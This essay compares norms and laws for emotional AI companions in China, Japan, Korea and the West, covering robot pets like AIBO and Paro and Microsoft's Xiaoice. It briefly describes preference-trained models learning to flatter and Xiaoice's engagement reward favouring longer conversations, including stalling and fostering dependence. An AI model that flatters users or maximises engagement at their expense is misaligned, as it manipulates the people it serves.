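# How China, Japan, Korea and the West differ over emotional AI companions

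## What companion AI is and how its norms can be compared

Companion AI is software or hardware that a company designs, or a person uses, for a continuing emotional relationship, with the system as a friend, partner or relative. Several governments wrote rules for such systems in 2025 and 2026, and the rules differ sharply over children. Since 15 July 2026, providers in China may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. California allows these companions, but the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the companion is an AI and to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

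Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, attribute the difference between Chinese and American regulation to political systems rather than culture: Chinese regulators prescribe technical measures and supervise them centrally, while American states rely on liability and the threat of lawsuits. The contrast is also shrinking. California's governor signed a second law in September 2026, which from 1 July 2027 will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Such rules can change even if Californians' views about teenagers and chatbots do not. Answering the larger questions of whether China, Japan, South Korea and the West want different things from emotional AI, and whether one standard could serve them all, therefore requires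 defining some terms first.

### Apps, chatbots and robots

The definition should include both design and use because either can occur without the other. A company may build a virtual girlfriend to whom nobody grows attached, and a widower may talk every evening to a program sold as an office assistant. Two Californian documents show how the choice of definition affects which products count. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" to give emotional support, simulate friendship or romance, and fulfil social needs. The definition in SB 243 doesn't mention marketing and instead covers systems that can give adaptive, human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion under the statute's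 wording but hardly does under the committee's. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) names its maker, OpenAI, among the companies that could face liability under the second law, which uses the same definition as SB 243.

Companion AI includes three kinds of system. Dedicated companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI in the United States or Xiaoice in China, are built for a relationship with the user. Their makers design the persona, voice and memory to encourage attachment, and they have a commercial interest in users returning. General chatbots such as ChatGPT are built for questions and work, but users may start to treat them as companions, as when someone who came for help with a spreadsheet ends up talking about their divorce. Physical robots, such as Sony's robot dog Aibo, add a body. Some never speak, and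 their owners grow attached by touching them, watching them move and looking after them.

Regulators have most trouble with the border between companion apps and general chatbots. One solution is to regulate behaviour instead of products. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on China's cybersecurity standards committee, with three criteria: the system has an active capability for recognising emotion, the result of that recognition affects its output, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". An exchange that meets two of them counts as emotional interaction. A chatbot drafting an invoice would meet none. If the same user then mentions a death in the family and the chatbot softens its tone and consoles them, it would meet at least two, so the same product could be regulated in one exchange and not in another. The test suits a voice app with a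 separate emotion detector better than a plain text model, which processes emotional cues along with the rest of the message and has no separate detector.

New York's legislators, by contrast, chose a broad definition. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a "covered AI companion" is any generative system with a natural language interface that provides ongoing, adaptive responses, with exemptions for narrow uses such as customer service. This definition covers nearly every chatbot, but its breadth makes the law's prohibitions vague. Interviewed about the law in Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

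Robots fit these definitions badly. SB 243 covers only systems with a natural language interface, so it excludes a robot dog that barks. In China, the law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) distinguishes layers of rules for chat services, virtual avatars and embodied machines, and the standards for humanoid robots deal with physical safety and liability. A robot that talks could presumably come under more than one layer. Although lawmakers wrote rules with attachment in mind, those rules largely don't cover owners' attachment to robots that don't talk.

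Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Users do the attributing, but designers can encourage it with a name, a sigh or a message at bedtime. Lawmakers often apply the word to these design features, as in SB 243's phrase "exhibiting anthropomorphic features". It is useful to distinguish the features from users' responses, because the same sigh may charm one user and irritate another.

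Emotional dependence means reliance on a companion for comfort that is hard to give up and displaces other relationships. Heavy use alone does not count as dependence. The Chinese measures come close to this definition. According to the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所, 2026), providers may not pander to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage the users' real relationships. California's rules for 2027 set a lower threshold for children, because operators must take measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. A fifteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot twice a week and sees friends on the other days is not dependent in the Chinese sense, but an operator that did nothing to stop the chatbot from inviting those confidences could be in breach of California's rules.

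### How a language model gets its emotional manner

Most new companions run on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, including novels, forum threads and advice columns. The model learns from these how people console, flirt and sulk in the languages they are written in. At this stage it has no settled manner of its own and can imitate a brisk doctor or a clinging lover equally well.

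Developers then narrow it down. They train the model on sample conversations in the style they want, and they collect ratings. Suppose a user writes that a colleague got the promotion the user had hoped for. The model drafts two replies. Reply A dwells on the hurt and asks how the user is feeling; reply B offers a line of sympathy and suggests a talk with the manager. A human rater, or a second AI model standing in for one, picks the better reply. From many thousands of such choices the developers fit a scoring model, commonly on the assumption that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

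P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of the two replies. They then adjust the language model so that it tends to produce replies with high scores.

The result therefore depends on who rates the replies and how developers combine the ratings. In an invented example, 90 per cent of raters in one office prefer reply A, but only 30 per cent do in another office of the same size. Fitted to each office separately, the formula puts A ahead by about 2.2 points in the first and behind by about 0.8 in the second. If developers pool the two offices, 60 per cent of raters prefer A and its lead is about 0.4, which describes neither office. Training pushes the model towards replies that score higher, so nearly every user can end up with a manner that only a modest majority of raters preferred. People also like agreement, so a model trained on their choices can learn to flatter.

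Many developers also write down how the model should behave, such as whether it may talk about having feelings or when it should suggest calling a friend. Raters can work from this document, and an AI grader can apply it directly. A model's alignment target is the description of good behaviour that developers train it to meet. The target may be a long published text, or it may exist only in the raters' instructions and habits. In both cases, the finished model may fail to meet it.

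The company that runs the app makes the final adjustments to the companion's behaviour. It can begin each conversation with instructions, usually hidden from the user, that tell the model to play a sarcastic older brother or a patient wife. It can also store notes about the user and give them to the model later, which lets a companion ask about last week's exam. Neither method retrains the model, although an app maker with enough data can do that too. Lawmakers have begun to regulate both the use of personal information and the training. From 1 January 2027, operators in New York may not let a companion use personal matters that a minor mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. Under the Chinese measures, training data must meet the requirements of "core socialist values".

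A companion from Seoul could therefore be warmer than one from Berlin because of the text it was trained on, the people who rated its replies, its written guidelines or a single paragraph of instructions. If the instructions explain the difference, it is evidence about a product team and rather weak evidence about Koreans or Germans.

### Four things that go by the name of culture

A norm is a shared expectation about which behaviour is acceptable, as distinct from a law or what people actually do. Nobody can observe norms about AI companions directly, so writers infer them from what designers build, what people say they approve of, what people do, or what the state permits. Writers often group these four kinds of evidence together as "culture", and each can mislead.

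Products reflect what companies expect to sell, possibly to a small and devoted minority. Surveys of approval come closest to measuring norms, but they collect private opinions, and a man who sees nothing wrong with having an AI girlfriend may still hide it because he expects others to mind. Usage figures include behaviour that users themselves may regret, and they also depend on price and on what else is available to a lonely person late at night. What the state permits depends on who drafted the rules and what they feared.

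China shows how much law, product design, use and opinion can differ within one country. In 2025 the State Council called for faster development of companion-type AI applications (董 and 汪, 2026). By July 2026 virtual partners for minors were illegal. The measures that contain the ban also encourage providers to expand into companionship for the elderly, and on the day the government announced them, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported an official acknowledging the benefits of AI in elderly care. The ban suggests that designers had built virtual partners that teenagers could use. A nineteen-year-old may still have one, but the law doesn't show whether she does or what she thinks of it. If she talked to one every night but told a pollster that such things are unhealthy, she would look like a sceptic in the poll and an enthusiast in the app's records.

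Laws are the easiest of the four to look up, so people rely on them too heavily. The draft of the Chinese measures, which Singer and Sheehan describe, would have prohibited AI systems from imitating the relatives of elderly users. The final text, which came less than four months later, has no such prohibition, but Chinese opinion about the practice is unlikely to have reversed in that time. Similarly, California's senators passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to none, but that vote does not measure how many Californians would object to a seventeen-year-old having a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

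Countries also borrow laws from one another. China's AI policy community follows American regulation closely and often adapts parts of it, according to Singer and Sheehan, and Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the lawsuit that a Florida mother brought against Character.AI after her son's suicide. If California and China both adopt break reminders, the two societies may share a worry, or officials in one may have borrowed the idea from the other. Cases in which one society copied another do not count as independent evidence, a difficulty that anthropologists call Galton's problem.

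"The West" and "East Asia" are loose labels. Going by the text of the bill, New York's law bars operators from giving minors a companion that states or implies any personal relationship with them, including friendship, or that suggests it experiences human emotions. China's ban covers virtual partners, relatives and similar intimate relationships, but a child under fourteen may use other human-like services with a parent's consent. New York therefore appears stricter than China on whether a chatbot may present itself to a child as a friend, while California, as of December 2026, is more permissive than either. Japan and South Korea have their own companies, courts and histories with these products, so a Chinese regulation is not evidence of public opinion in either country.

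Even a sound national survey is a weak guide to an individual's views. Suppose people in two countries rate AI companions on a seven-point scale, with averages of 4.2 and 3.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each country. With a large enough sample, a researcher could be very confident that the countries differ. Yet if the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the country with the higher average would give a higher rating than a random person from the other only about 57 per cent of the time. A developer who used nationality to decide how warm a companion should be would therefore do only slightly better than chance.

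## Robot pets in Japan and abroad, 1999 to 2014

Sony began selling its robot dog AIBO in 1999. The name abbreviates "artificial intelligence robot" and sounds like the Japanese word for a companion. The robot cost ¥250,000, and the first batch for Japan sold out in twenty minutes. *Remembering AIBO* (Nippon.com) puts that batch at 3,000 units, while *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) puts it at 5,000. Sony had aimed the robot at male technophiles in their thirties, but it also attracted women in their fifties and older. Owners dressed their AIBOs and met to watch them play.

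### How the designers invited attachment

AIBO's engineers wanted owners to feel a "sense of life", which they thought required surprise as well as realistic movement. They rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics so that AIBO should love its owners but might sometimes say "nasty things" back to them. They gave it a software model of emotion and let it learn through four stages from infancy to adulthood, so that each robot's personality would depend on its surroundings and its owner. The emotion model came from the American psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere recognise the same few basic emotions in a face, although many writers later treated AIBO as typically Japanese.

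AIBO's small habits also mattered to owners. In Deccan Chronicle's *Japanese now have funerals for robotic pet dogs*, one owner described how it cocked its leg and made a tinkling sound, as if urinating.

Paro is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal. Takanori Shibata of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a government laboratory, started work on it in 1993, and the eighth version went on sale in Japan in 2005. *Seal Robot, PARO as Neurological Therapeutic Medical Device for Dementia Patients* (Shibata, 2016) lists twelve touch sensors, sensitive whiskers, two light sensors, three microphones and a posture sensor. Seven motors move the neck, flippers and eyelids. Paro can learn a new name, has the recorded voice of a real pup and charges through a plug shaped like a baby's dummy. Its activity follows a daily rhythm of morning, daytime and night. Shibata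 and colleagues (2008) wrote that people could interpret such behaviour "as though the robots have hearts and feelings".

Shibata chose an animal because the project began with animal therapy. In *An Appealing Therapeutic Robot for Eldercare* (2014), an article in the government magazine *Highlighting Japan*, he explained that people benefit from pets, but that some people and places cannot have live ones because of allergies, bites, infections or house rules. The team had also built robot dogs and cats, but its earlier tests had shown that people's prior knowledge strongly affected how they judged such a robot. A seal was therefore probably a safer choice than a cat, because hardly anyone has held one and few users would notice if it moved wrongly.

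### Funerals for robot dogs

Sony stopped making AIBO in 2006 and later closed its repair service. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, founded a company called A-FUN to repair the robots. Its staff call repairs "surgery" and the robots they take spare parts from "organ donors". Some owners found it hard to part with a robot that was beyond repair, so Norimatsu asked a Buddhist priest, Bungen Ōi, to hold memorial services. *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity* (Hsu, 2015) describes one held in January 2015 at the 450-year-old Kofukuji temple in Isumi. The priest prayed there for the peaceful passage of the robots' souls, according to *Japanese owners hold funerals for 'dead' robot dogs* (The Japan Times, 2015).

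White and Katsuno observed a later service for 109 robots in 2018. Ōi's written prayer stated that there is "no difference between inanimate and animate objects" and that people had gathered to feel this connection. He told the two anthropologists that he had never understood the teaching that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees have Buddha-nature until AIBO let him feel it. When they pressed him on how a robot could have this effect, he smiled and answered "divine mercy". A technology consultant who owned companion robots said more bluntly that possessions seemed to have a spirit "because I want to think so".

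The grief seems to have been real. One owner said of their AIBO, "I never thought there was a limit to his life." But the funerals also had a practical purpose, because A-FUN's staff used the robots for parts afterwards. About fifty people watched the 2018 funeral, and A-FUN employees outnumbered the owners. Sony had sold 150,000 AIBOs, so the funerals are poor evidence of what most owners believed.

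### The animism thesis and its critics

Scholars and engineers had already attributed Japan's interest in robots to animism, the belief or habit of treating objects and natural things as having a spirit, and the funerals fitted this explanation. Shinto holds that gods take form in rivers, trees and mountains, and Buddhist thought in Japan contains similar ideas. Since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, people have held services for worn-out sewing needles. According to this explanation, people who grow up with such customs draw no firm line between living and manufactured things, so they easily accept a machine as a companion.

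*Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (Šabanović, 2014) names Geraci, Kaplan and Kitano among the scholars who point to such cultural factors. Several leading roboticists agreed. Masahiro Mori wrote in 1981 that robots have Buddha-nature. Atsuo Takanishi of Waseda University argued that Japanese people treat everything as if it had a soul, and linked this to the side of the brain they use to process natural sounds. The anthropologist Anne Allison was more careful, using the term "techno-animism" to separate recent talk of spirits in technology from the older religious and nativist versions.

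Critics answer that the tradition is partly a recent invention. Šabanović describes the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where about a hundred robots cleaned, gave directions and looked after children while the economy ministry promoted "partner robots" as a growth industry. The organisers displayed Edo-period mechanical dolls at the entrance to the robot pavilion as ancestors of the modern machines. Those dolls had become relatively obscure before enthusiasts revived them in the 1960s, and popular pictures of the 1930s showed robots as threatening machines from abroad. Japan had Shinto and Buddhism throughout this period, so animism alone cannot explain the change from threatening robots to friendly ones.

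The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues against the thesis on political grounds. In 2007 the Japanese government published Innovation 25, which envisioned life in 2025 with robots throughout the home. According to a review by The Japan Society, Robertson argues that the plan promoted patriarchal values and resembled wartime propaganda. The review summarises her argument as "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism". Fiction also influenced robot design. When AIST engineers designed a humanoid called HRP-2, they considered copying the cartoon robot Astro Boy. They decided against it mainly for technical reasons, but also because they feared complaints about making a boy work. They hired an artist from the robot series *Patlabor* instead. Paro's makers supply each seal with a birth certificate in the style of a Japanese family register.

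These histories show who promoted the idea of a robot-loving nation, but they do not show that buyers lacked animist habits. A slogan about spirits in objects may well sell better where the idea is familiar. One weakness of Šabanović's interviews is that the roboticists spoke in English to a foreign researcher who they knew was comparing Japan with the United States, which encourages talk of culture. However, they make the same claims in their publications. The most plausible account is White and Katsuno's, in which people learn to sense life in a robot through play, and companies design for that response and refine it. Religious custom may help this process without being necessary for it.

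### What visitors in seven countries thought of Paro

Shibata and colleagues had meanwhile surveyed people in seven countries. They displayed Paro at exhibitions, let visitors stroke it, and gave those who were willing a form asking them to rate thirteen items, such as "Cute", "Lively" and "I want it for myself", on a five-point scale.

| Country | Exhibition | Forms returned | Complete forms | Relatively high scores on |
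|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo, 2000 | 785 | 641 | appeal |
| UK | London, 2002 | 440 | 320 | lifelikeness |
| Sweden | Stockholm, 2003–2006 | 133 | 111 | lifelikeness |
| Italy | Rome, 2003 | 95 | 76 | lifelikeness |
| South Korea | City hall, 2003 | 180 | 118 | appeal |
| Brunei | Trade fair, 2004 | 98 | 83 | both |
| US | New York, 2006 | 123 | 70 | both |

Ratings were favourable everywhere and very similar overall. To look for subtler differences, the team used principal component analysis, which condensed many correlated answers into two combined scores. The first, which could be called "lifelikeness", combined items such as lively, expressive, natural and relaxing. The second, "appeal", combined cute with wanting to pet the robot, talk to it and own it. Visitors in Japan and Korea tended to score higher on appeal, while those in Britain, Sweden and especially Italy tended to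 score higher on lifelikeness.

The pattern fits poorly with the animism thesis. If animism made Japanese visitors readier to sense life in a machine, they should have stood out on lifelikeness, but the Europeans did. The paper concluded instead that Europeans would respond to Paro as therapy, while Japanese and Koreans would enjoy it as a pet. That goes well beyond the data, since none of the thirteen items mentioned therapy.

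The survey is weak evidence for any national difference. Visitors to a robot exhibition are unlikely to represent their country, many were children whose parents helped them with the form, and Paro's developer led the study. Japan supplied 45 per cent of the complete forms, so its visitors weighed heavily in the two combined scores. The team ran significance tests on the differences between men and women and between people who did and did not like animals, but it only plotted the national averages. Language may also have affected the ratings. Visitors in the three European countries gave lower ratings to "I want to talk to it", and the team thought this was probably because Paro did not yet understand their languages.

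### A pet in Japan, a therapy abroad

Sales seemed to confirm the split. Shibata reported in *Integration of therapeutic robot, Paro, into welfare systems* that individuals had bought about 70 per cent of the first 1,300 or so Paros in Japan, and considered this consistent with the survey. By about 2013 Japan had more than 2,000 Paros, and individuals had bought 60 per cent of them. In several European countries, all the buyers were institutions.

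However, how Paro reached buyers varied by country. In Denmark, a dementia centre in Copenhagen tried out twelve Paros, and the Danish Technological Institute then distributed the robot only to welfare institutions and hospitals, so Danish uptake is weak evidence of whether households wanted robot pets. The institute also trained therapists and carers, and in 2012 home-care workers began taking Paros to elderly people after asking relatives for permission. Web Japan's *Cuddly Robot Comforts the Elderly* (2009) reported a plan to place 1,000 Paros in Danish nursing facilities by 2011. Shibata's figures from about 2013 give roughly 300, although more than 70 per cent of municipalities had adopted the robot.

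The US Food and Drug Administration certified Paro in 2009 as a Class II (moderate-risk) medical device and classed it as a biofeedback device. Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.5050*, a copy of the federal rule, defines a biofeedback device as one that signals a patient's physiological state, such as brain waves or muscle activity, so that the patient can learn to control it. A robot seal that responds to stroking fits this definition loosely at best, but the certification had practical value. By 2019, according to AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019), Medicare and private insurers accepted claims for Paro therapy prescribed for anxiety, pain, depression and behavioural problems.

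In Japan, by contrast, Paro is a "welfare device" (Shibata, 2022, *Biofeedback Medical Device, PARO*). Three prefectures had begun to support its use by 2014, and national health insurance coverage was still under consideration. An American nursing home could therefore treat Paro as a prescribed therapy while a Japanese family bought the same machine as a pet. Shibata also observed that most Japanese people neither knew of animal therapy nor believed in it. If so, unfamiliarity with animal therapy explains part of the difference, and that part doesn't require any special feeling for robots.

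### Robots in Japanese care homes

Care homes are a harder test of Japan's supposed enthusiasm for robots, because staff there have to work with them. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) reports that 17.6 per cent of Japanese nursing homes used at least one robot in 2016 and 26 per cent did in 2017. Most of these robots were monitors that detect a fall or an empty bed. Only 2.8 per cent of homes had a communication robot, the category that includes Paro, so the overall increase is weak evidence that homes were adopting robots for companionship.

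The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a care home in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, that he calls Sakura. The home tried three robots for six weeks each: Hug, which lifts people; Pepper, a humanoid that leads recreation; and Paro. It kept none of them. In *Relatives and Robots*, by the anthropologist Jason Danely, Wright says that over 80 per cent of the care workers reported back pain, yet they rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one said the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Staff also had to clean, store, update and move the robots. Wright had earlier spent three months with the engineers running the national care-robot project, and few of them shared the government's grand visions either.

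Residents were often warmer towards the robots than staff were. Some welcomed them, particularly Paro, according to Anne Allison's review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. But Paro's successes could depend on careful work by carers. Shibata's slides describe an elderly person with dementia who disliked the seal at first. Carers learned that the resident had once kept a dog called Saburō, gave Paro that name and asked the resident to look after it. Regular contact then eased the resident's anxiety. Takahashi watched a nurse bring Aibo and Paro to a group of residents, whose excitement soon wore off. When the nurse sat down beside them, they talked happily with her while holding the seal.

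A columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) found a Pepper robot slumped in the corner of a Japanese care facility. Staff restarted it to lead an exercise class, while a human handler beside it made the same movements.

Wright describes a resident with dementia, whom he calls Ito, who loved animals and wanted to eat with the robot seal Paro and take it to her room. She spoke to people less often. Some carers thought this was good for her, while others feared that she was withdrawing into her own world. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, objects that Wright's book never establishes how Ito felt. Hundt suggests that she may have found the seal soothing or used it as a polite way to escape a noisy room, but doesn't claim to know which, and adds that Paro's cost and the extra work for staff remain obstacles. But if Ito was content, Sakura's decision to give up the robot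 reflects what suited its staff rather than what she wanted.

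## How Xiaoice was designed and deployed, 2014 to 2022

Microsoft released Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot whose name means "Little Ice", in May 2014. Unlike Paro, which a carer had to bring to the residents of Sakura, Xiaoice ran inside messaging apps that its users already had on their phones, so they could write to it, and later talk to it, at any hour. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes in unusual detail how it worked, and gives its designers' main goal as an AI companion with which users form long-term emotional connections. Zhou, Li and their two colleagues all worked for Microsoft, and two of the four went on to run the company that took Xiaoice over. Their paper is therefore good evidence of what they were trying to build, but weaker evidence of how well it served its users.

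### Conversation as a decision problem

Xiaoice's designers wanted conversations to last, whereas assistants such as Siri are designed to finish the user's task quickly. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) gives the example of a user who asks the time. The chatbot first replies with something else, tells the time only at the end of the exchange, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. According to Microsoft's *Much more than a chatbot*, the team began by throwing away data from users who asked for facts or gave simple commands, and kept the data that would help it build an attractive personality.

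The designers measured success in conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one conversation:

CPS = total number of turns / number of sessions

They described the conversation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices. Each choice brings a reward, and what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For Xiaoice, the state summarises the conversation so far and the actions are possible replies. The user's response to a reply supplies the reward and leads to a new state. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action a = π(s) in every state s.

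Some of Xiaoice's actions last for several turns. When it starts a storytelling skill, for example, that skill chooses each reply until the story ends. These longer actions, which mathematicians call "options", give the system a hierarchy in which one policy chooses the skill and a separate policy inside each skill chooses what to write.

The aim was to find the policies with the highest expected CPS. The simplest reward that fits this aim is one point per turn, which makes the total reward in a session of T turns

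r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = T

and makes the best policy the one that produces the longest conversations. A chatbot could exploit such a reward by asking "what do you mean?" again and again, which can prolong a conversation for a while. The team therefore averaged CPS over one to six months and millions of users, reasoning that few people would go back to a boring chatbot. This penalises tedium, but it doesn't penalise a chatbot that charms someone into staying up all night.

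In practice, engineers wrote many of Xiaoice's rules by hand, trained separate components for other decisions, and kept the changes that did well in tests. CPS shaped Xiaoice mainly by influencing which changes they kept. Xiaoice did not learn its behaviour by solving this mathematical problem, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the effectiveness of one unified framework "remains to be proved".

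### How Xiaoice answered one message

One published conversation shows how the parts of Xiaoice's design worked together. A user, whose profile lists him as a 25-year-old salesman, tells Xiaoice that he is nervous because his company wants him to sing lead in a competition. Xiaoice encourages him and mentions that its own idol, Ashin of the band Mayday, is also a lead singer. Later it offers him a hug and suggests a good night's sleep. When he says he is going to bed, Xiaoice answers that it will see its idol in its dreams, and he asks, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

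The empathetic computing module processes this message first. Where necessary, it rewrites the text to make sense on its own. This message already names Ashin, but when the user later writes that he has never heard of "that", the module replaces the word with a song title, and it expands a bare "Okay" into a request to send the song. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, then estimate whether the user has changed the topic, which of eleven kinds of speech act he is performing, which of five emotions he feels, and whether his opinion of the topic is positive, negative or neutral. They label the topic as music and Ashin, the message as a request, his mood as neutral after earlier sadness and nerves, and his opinion as neutral. The module adds what it has stored about him, including his job, his interest in singing and his quiet, serious personality.

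These labels form a vector, e_Q, that describes the user. The module also calculates a vector e_R that describes the reply it should give. In this case the reply should stay on the topic, give information, sound happy and positive, and suit a sympathetic and affectionate 18-year-old girl. The full state is

s = (Q_c, C, e_Q, e_R)

where Q_c is the rewritten message and C is the earlier conversation.

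The dialogue manager uses this state to choose a skill. Plain text normally goes to Core Chat, the system for general conversation, while a photograph goes to a skill that comments on images. A topic manager changes the subject when Xiaoice has too little to say or the user seems bored, as when he sends only "OK" or "go on". Zhou and colleagues explain that Xiaoice brought up the song because it detected that the user did not know Ashin and was about to end the conversation. One of the two signs they cite is his remark that he was going to bed. He chose to continue by asking the next question, and the conversation ran for nine more turns, in which Xiaoice played him the song and offered to remind him to buy concert tickets.

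Core Chat collects candidate replies from three sources. It retrieves up to 400 from a database of messages and the replies that people or Xiaoice once gave to them. It finds up to 400 more sentences in lectures and news reports, with the help of a map of related topics. A neural network also writes up to 20 new replies. The network first combines the descriptions of the user and of the intended reply:

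v = σ(W_Q⊤ e_Q + W_R⊤ e_R)

The matrices W_Q and W_R hold weights learned from data, and σ converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. The network then writes the reply R word by word. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each of which depends on the words before it:

p(R | Q_c, e_Q, e_R) = ∏ₜ p(rₜ | Q_c, e_Q, e_R, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Because the model uses v to generate every word, its answer to the same question can vary with the persona or the user. The researchers had tested this idea on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. When the question was "Do you love me?", the model's reply to one character included a declaration of love and a wish to marry her, while its replies to others included only the declaration of love.

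A ranker then scores all the candidates on how well they fit the message, the whole conversation and the intended emotional tone. For replies from the database, it also compares the message that each reply originally answered with the new one. Xiaoice picks at random among the replies above a certain score. To the question about Ashin it answered, "Why not? You don't like him?" If no candidate is good enough, it uses a line that an editor wrote, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?"

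The ranker learned from replies that people had rated 0, 1 or 2. A 0 meant the reply was likely to end the conversation, a 1 that it would keep the conversation going, and a 2 that it was empathetic, suited the persona and would probably drive the conversation forward. In one training example, a user complains of stomach pain. Asking whether the user had been drinking hot water earned a 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" earned a 2. Because the scale combined empathy and engagement in a single number, a kind reply that ended the conversation by sending the user to rest or see a doctor could not score highly.

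By May 2018 Xiaoice had collected more than 30 billion message-and-reply pairs from its own conversations, and 70 per cent of its replies came from this store. Unlike today's companions, it mostly reused sentences instead of writing new ones. In ratings by three judges, replies from the neural network alone averaged 0.40, those from retrieval alone 0.87, and those from the two combined 1.09.

Xiaoice also had 230 skills, from identifying food in photographs to counting sheep with people who could not sleep. One of the most popular, "Comforting Me for 33 Days", started when the system detected extremely negative emotion. It had run in more than 50 million sessions.

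### A persona taken from polite users

To choose a persona for WeChat, China's leading messaging app, the team collected the conversations of millions of people. It labelled a person's persona "desired" if they didn't swear, bully others or make inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women. The team therefore made Xiaoice an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and who never showed off her knowledge. When one user asked whether she had also been 18 the year before, Xiaoice replied that she had wished to stay 18 forever and the wish had come true. Fortune (2016) gave her age as 17.

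This method identifies people who behave well online, but not whom users would like as a companion. The designers themselves chose to move from polite young women to an affectionate teenage girl. Xiaoice's users were also quite unlike the people the team had modelled it on. In Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men*, the head of Xiaoice, Li Di, said that 75 per cent of its Chinese users were male and that most came from small towns and villages.

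Zhou and colleagues write that a persona has to take cultural differences into account, and that they designed different personas for different platforms and regions, guided by large-scale analysis of human conversations. But they describe this analysis only for WeChat.

### What the figures measured

The designers reported rapid growth over six generations of Xiaoice:

| Release | Countries | CPS | Users (millions) |
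|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | China | 5 | 2.9 |
| July 2014 | China | 7 | 5 |
| August 2015 | China, Japan | 19 | 20 |
| August 2016 | China, Japan, US | 23 | 150 |
| August 2017 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 23 | 500 |
| July 2018 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 23 | 660 |

The company called these people "active users" but defined them as subscribers, so the total probably includes many who tried the chatbot once and left. Chen (2021), reporting for the news agency AFP, put the number of users in China alone at 150 million.

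For comparison, the designers put CPS at 1 to 3 for personal assistants, 14.6 for Amazon's best experimental chatbots and 9 for conversations between people, with the last figure taken from their own user study. Xiaoice's higher score does not necessarily mean that people preferred its company, since two friends may stop texting because one has to work or because they will meet that evening.

A/B tests, which compare users given a new version with users who keep the old one, helped engineers decide what to add. In a month-long test, the topic manager raised the CPS of Core Chat by 0.5. In a two-week test, adding the neural network and the sentences from lectures and news to the database of paired messages also raised it by 0.5. Commenting on images doubled the CPS of conversations that contained images. The designers don't report group sizes or margins of error, so the precision of these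 results is unknown.

In a test of the empathetic computing module on users of the social network Weibo, CPS did not change significantly, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The designers credit the module with strengthening Xiaoice's emotional connections, but if it did, CPS did not reflect this. The published figure compares user numbers before and after, with no figure for a control group, so promotion or word of mouth could have produced the same growth.

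More seriously, CPS cannot distinguish a user Xiaoice has helped from one who depends on it. Suppose one woman has two conversations of 23 turns after a break-up, feels better and stops. Another has three such conversations every night and no longer answers her friends' messages. Both have a CPS of 23. By the other main measure, the number of active users, the second woman would be a success and the first a loss.

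Both effects can also occur in the same person. Sixth Tone interviewed a disabled man in Hebei, whom it called Ming Xuan, who said a message from Xiaoice had stopped him from killing himself after a break-up when he was 22. Two years later he regarded the chatbot as his girlfriend, and the magazine described him as one of the users who had become emotionally dependent. But he still hoped to meet someone, and his shelves were full of advice on how to charm women. Data on conversation turns and sessions could not show whether Xiaoice had been good for him.

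The designers knew of the danger. They ask whether a user should remain in control if she is isolating herself by talking only to Xiaoice, and answer that users should be in control unless the system detects that they may harm themselves or others. They also admit that Xiaoice's "perfect" personality could give users unrealistic expectations and lead to addiction. Their main safeguards were these:

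- A session timed out after 30 minutes, so that users had to take a short break.
- If somebody started a long conversation at two in the morning, Xiaoice could suggest going to bed.
- Users should always know that they were talking to a machine, one that could "never replace a human companion".
- Group activities should help users make connections with other people.

Xiaoice's developers added the timeout after finding extremely long conversations in their records, including one in China that lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. A break every half hour is sensible for someone in a conversation that long, but it would do little for a user who talks to Xiaoice for 25 minutes every night instead of calling a friend. Chen reports that use peaked between 11 pm and 1 am, which Li Di defended by saying that Xiaoice was better than "lying in bed staring at the ceiling".

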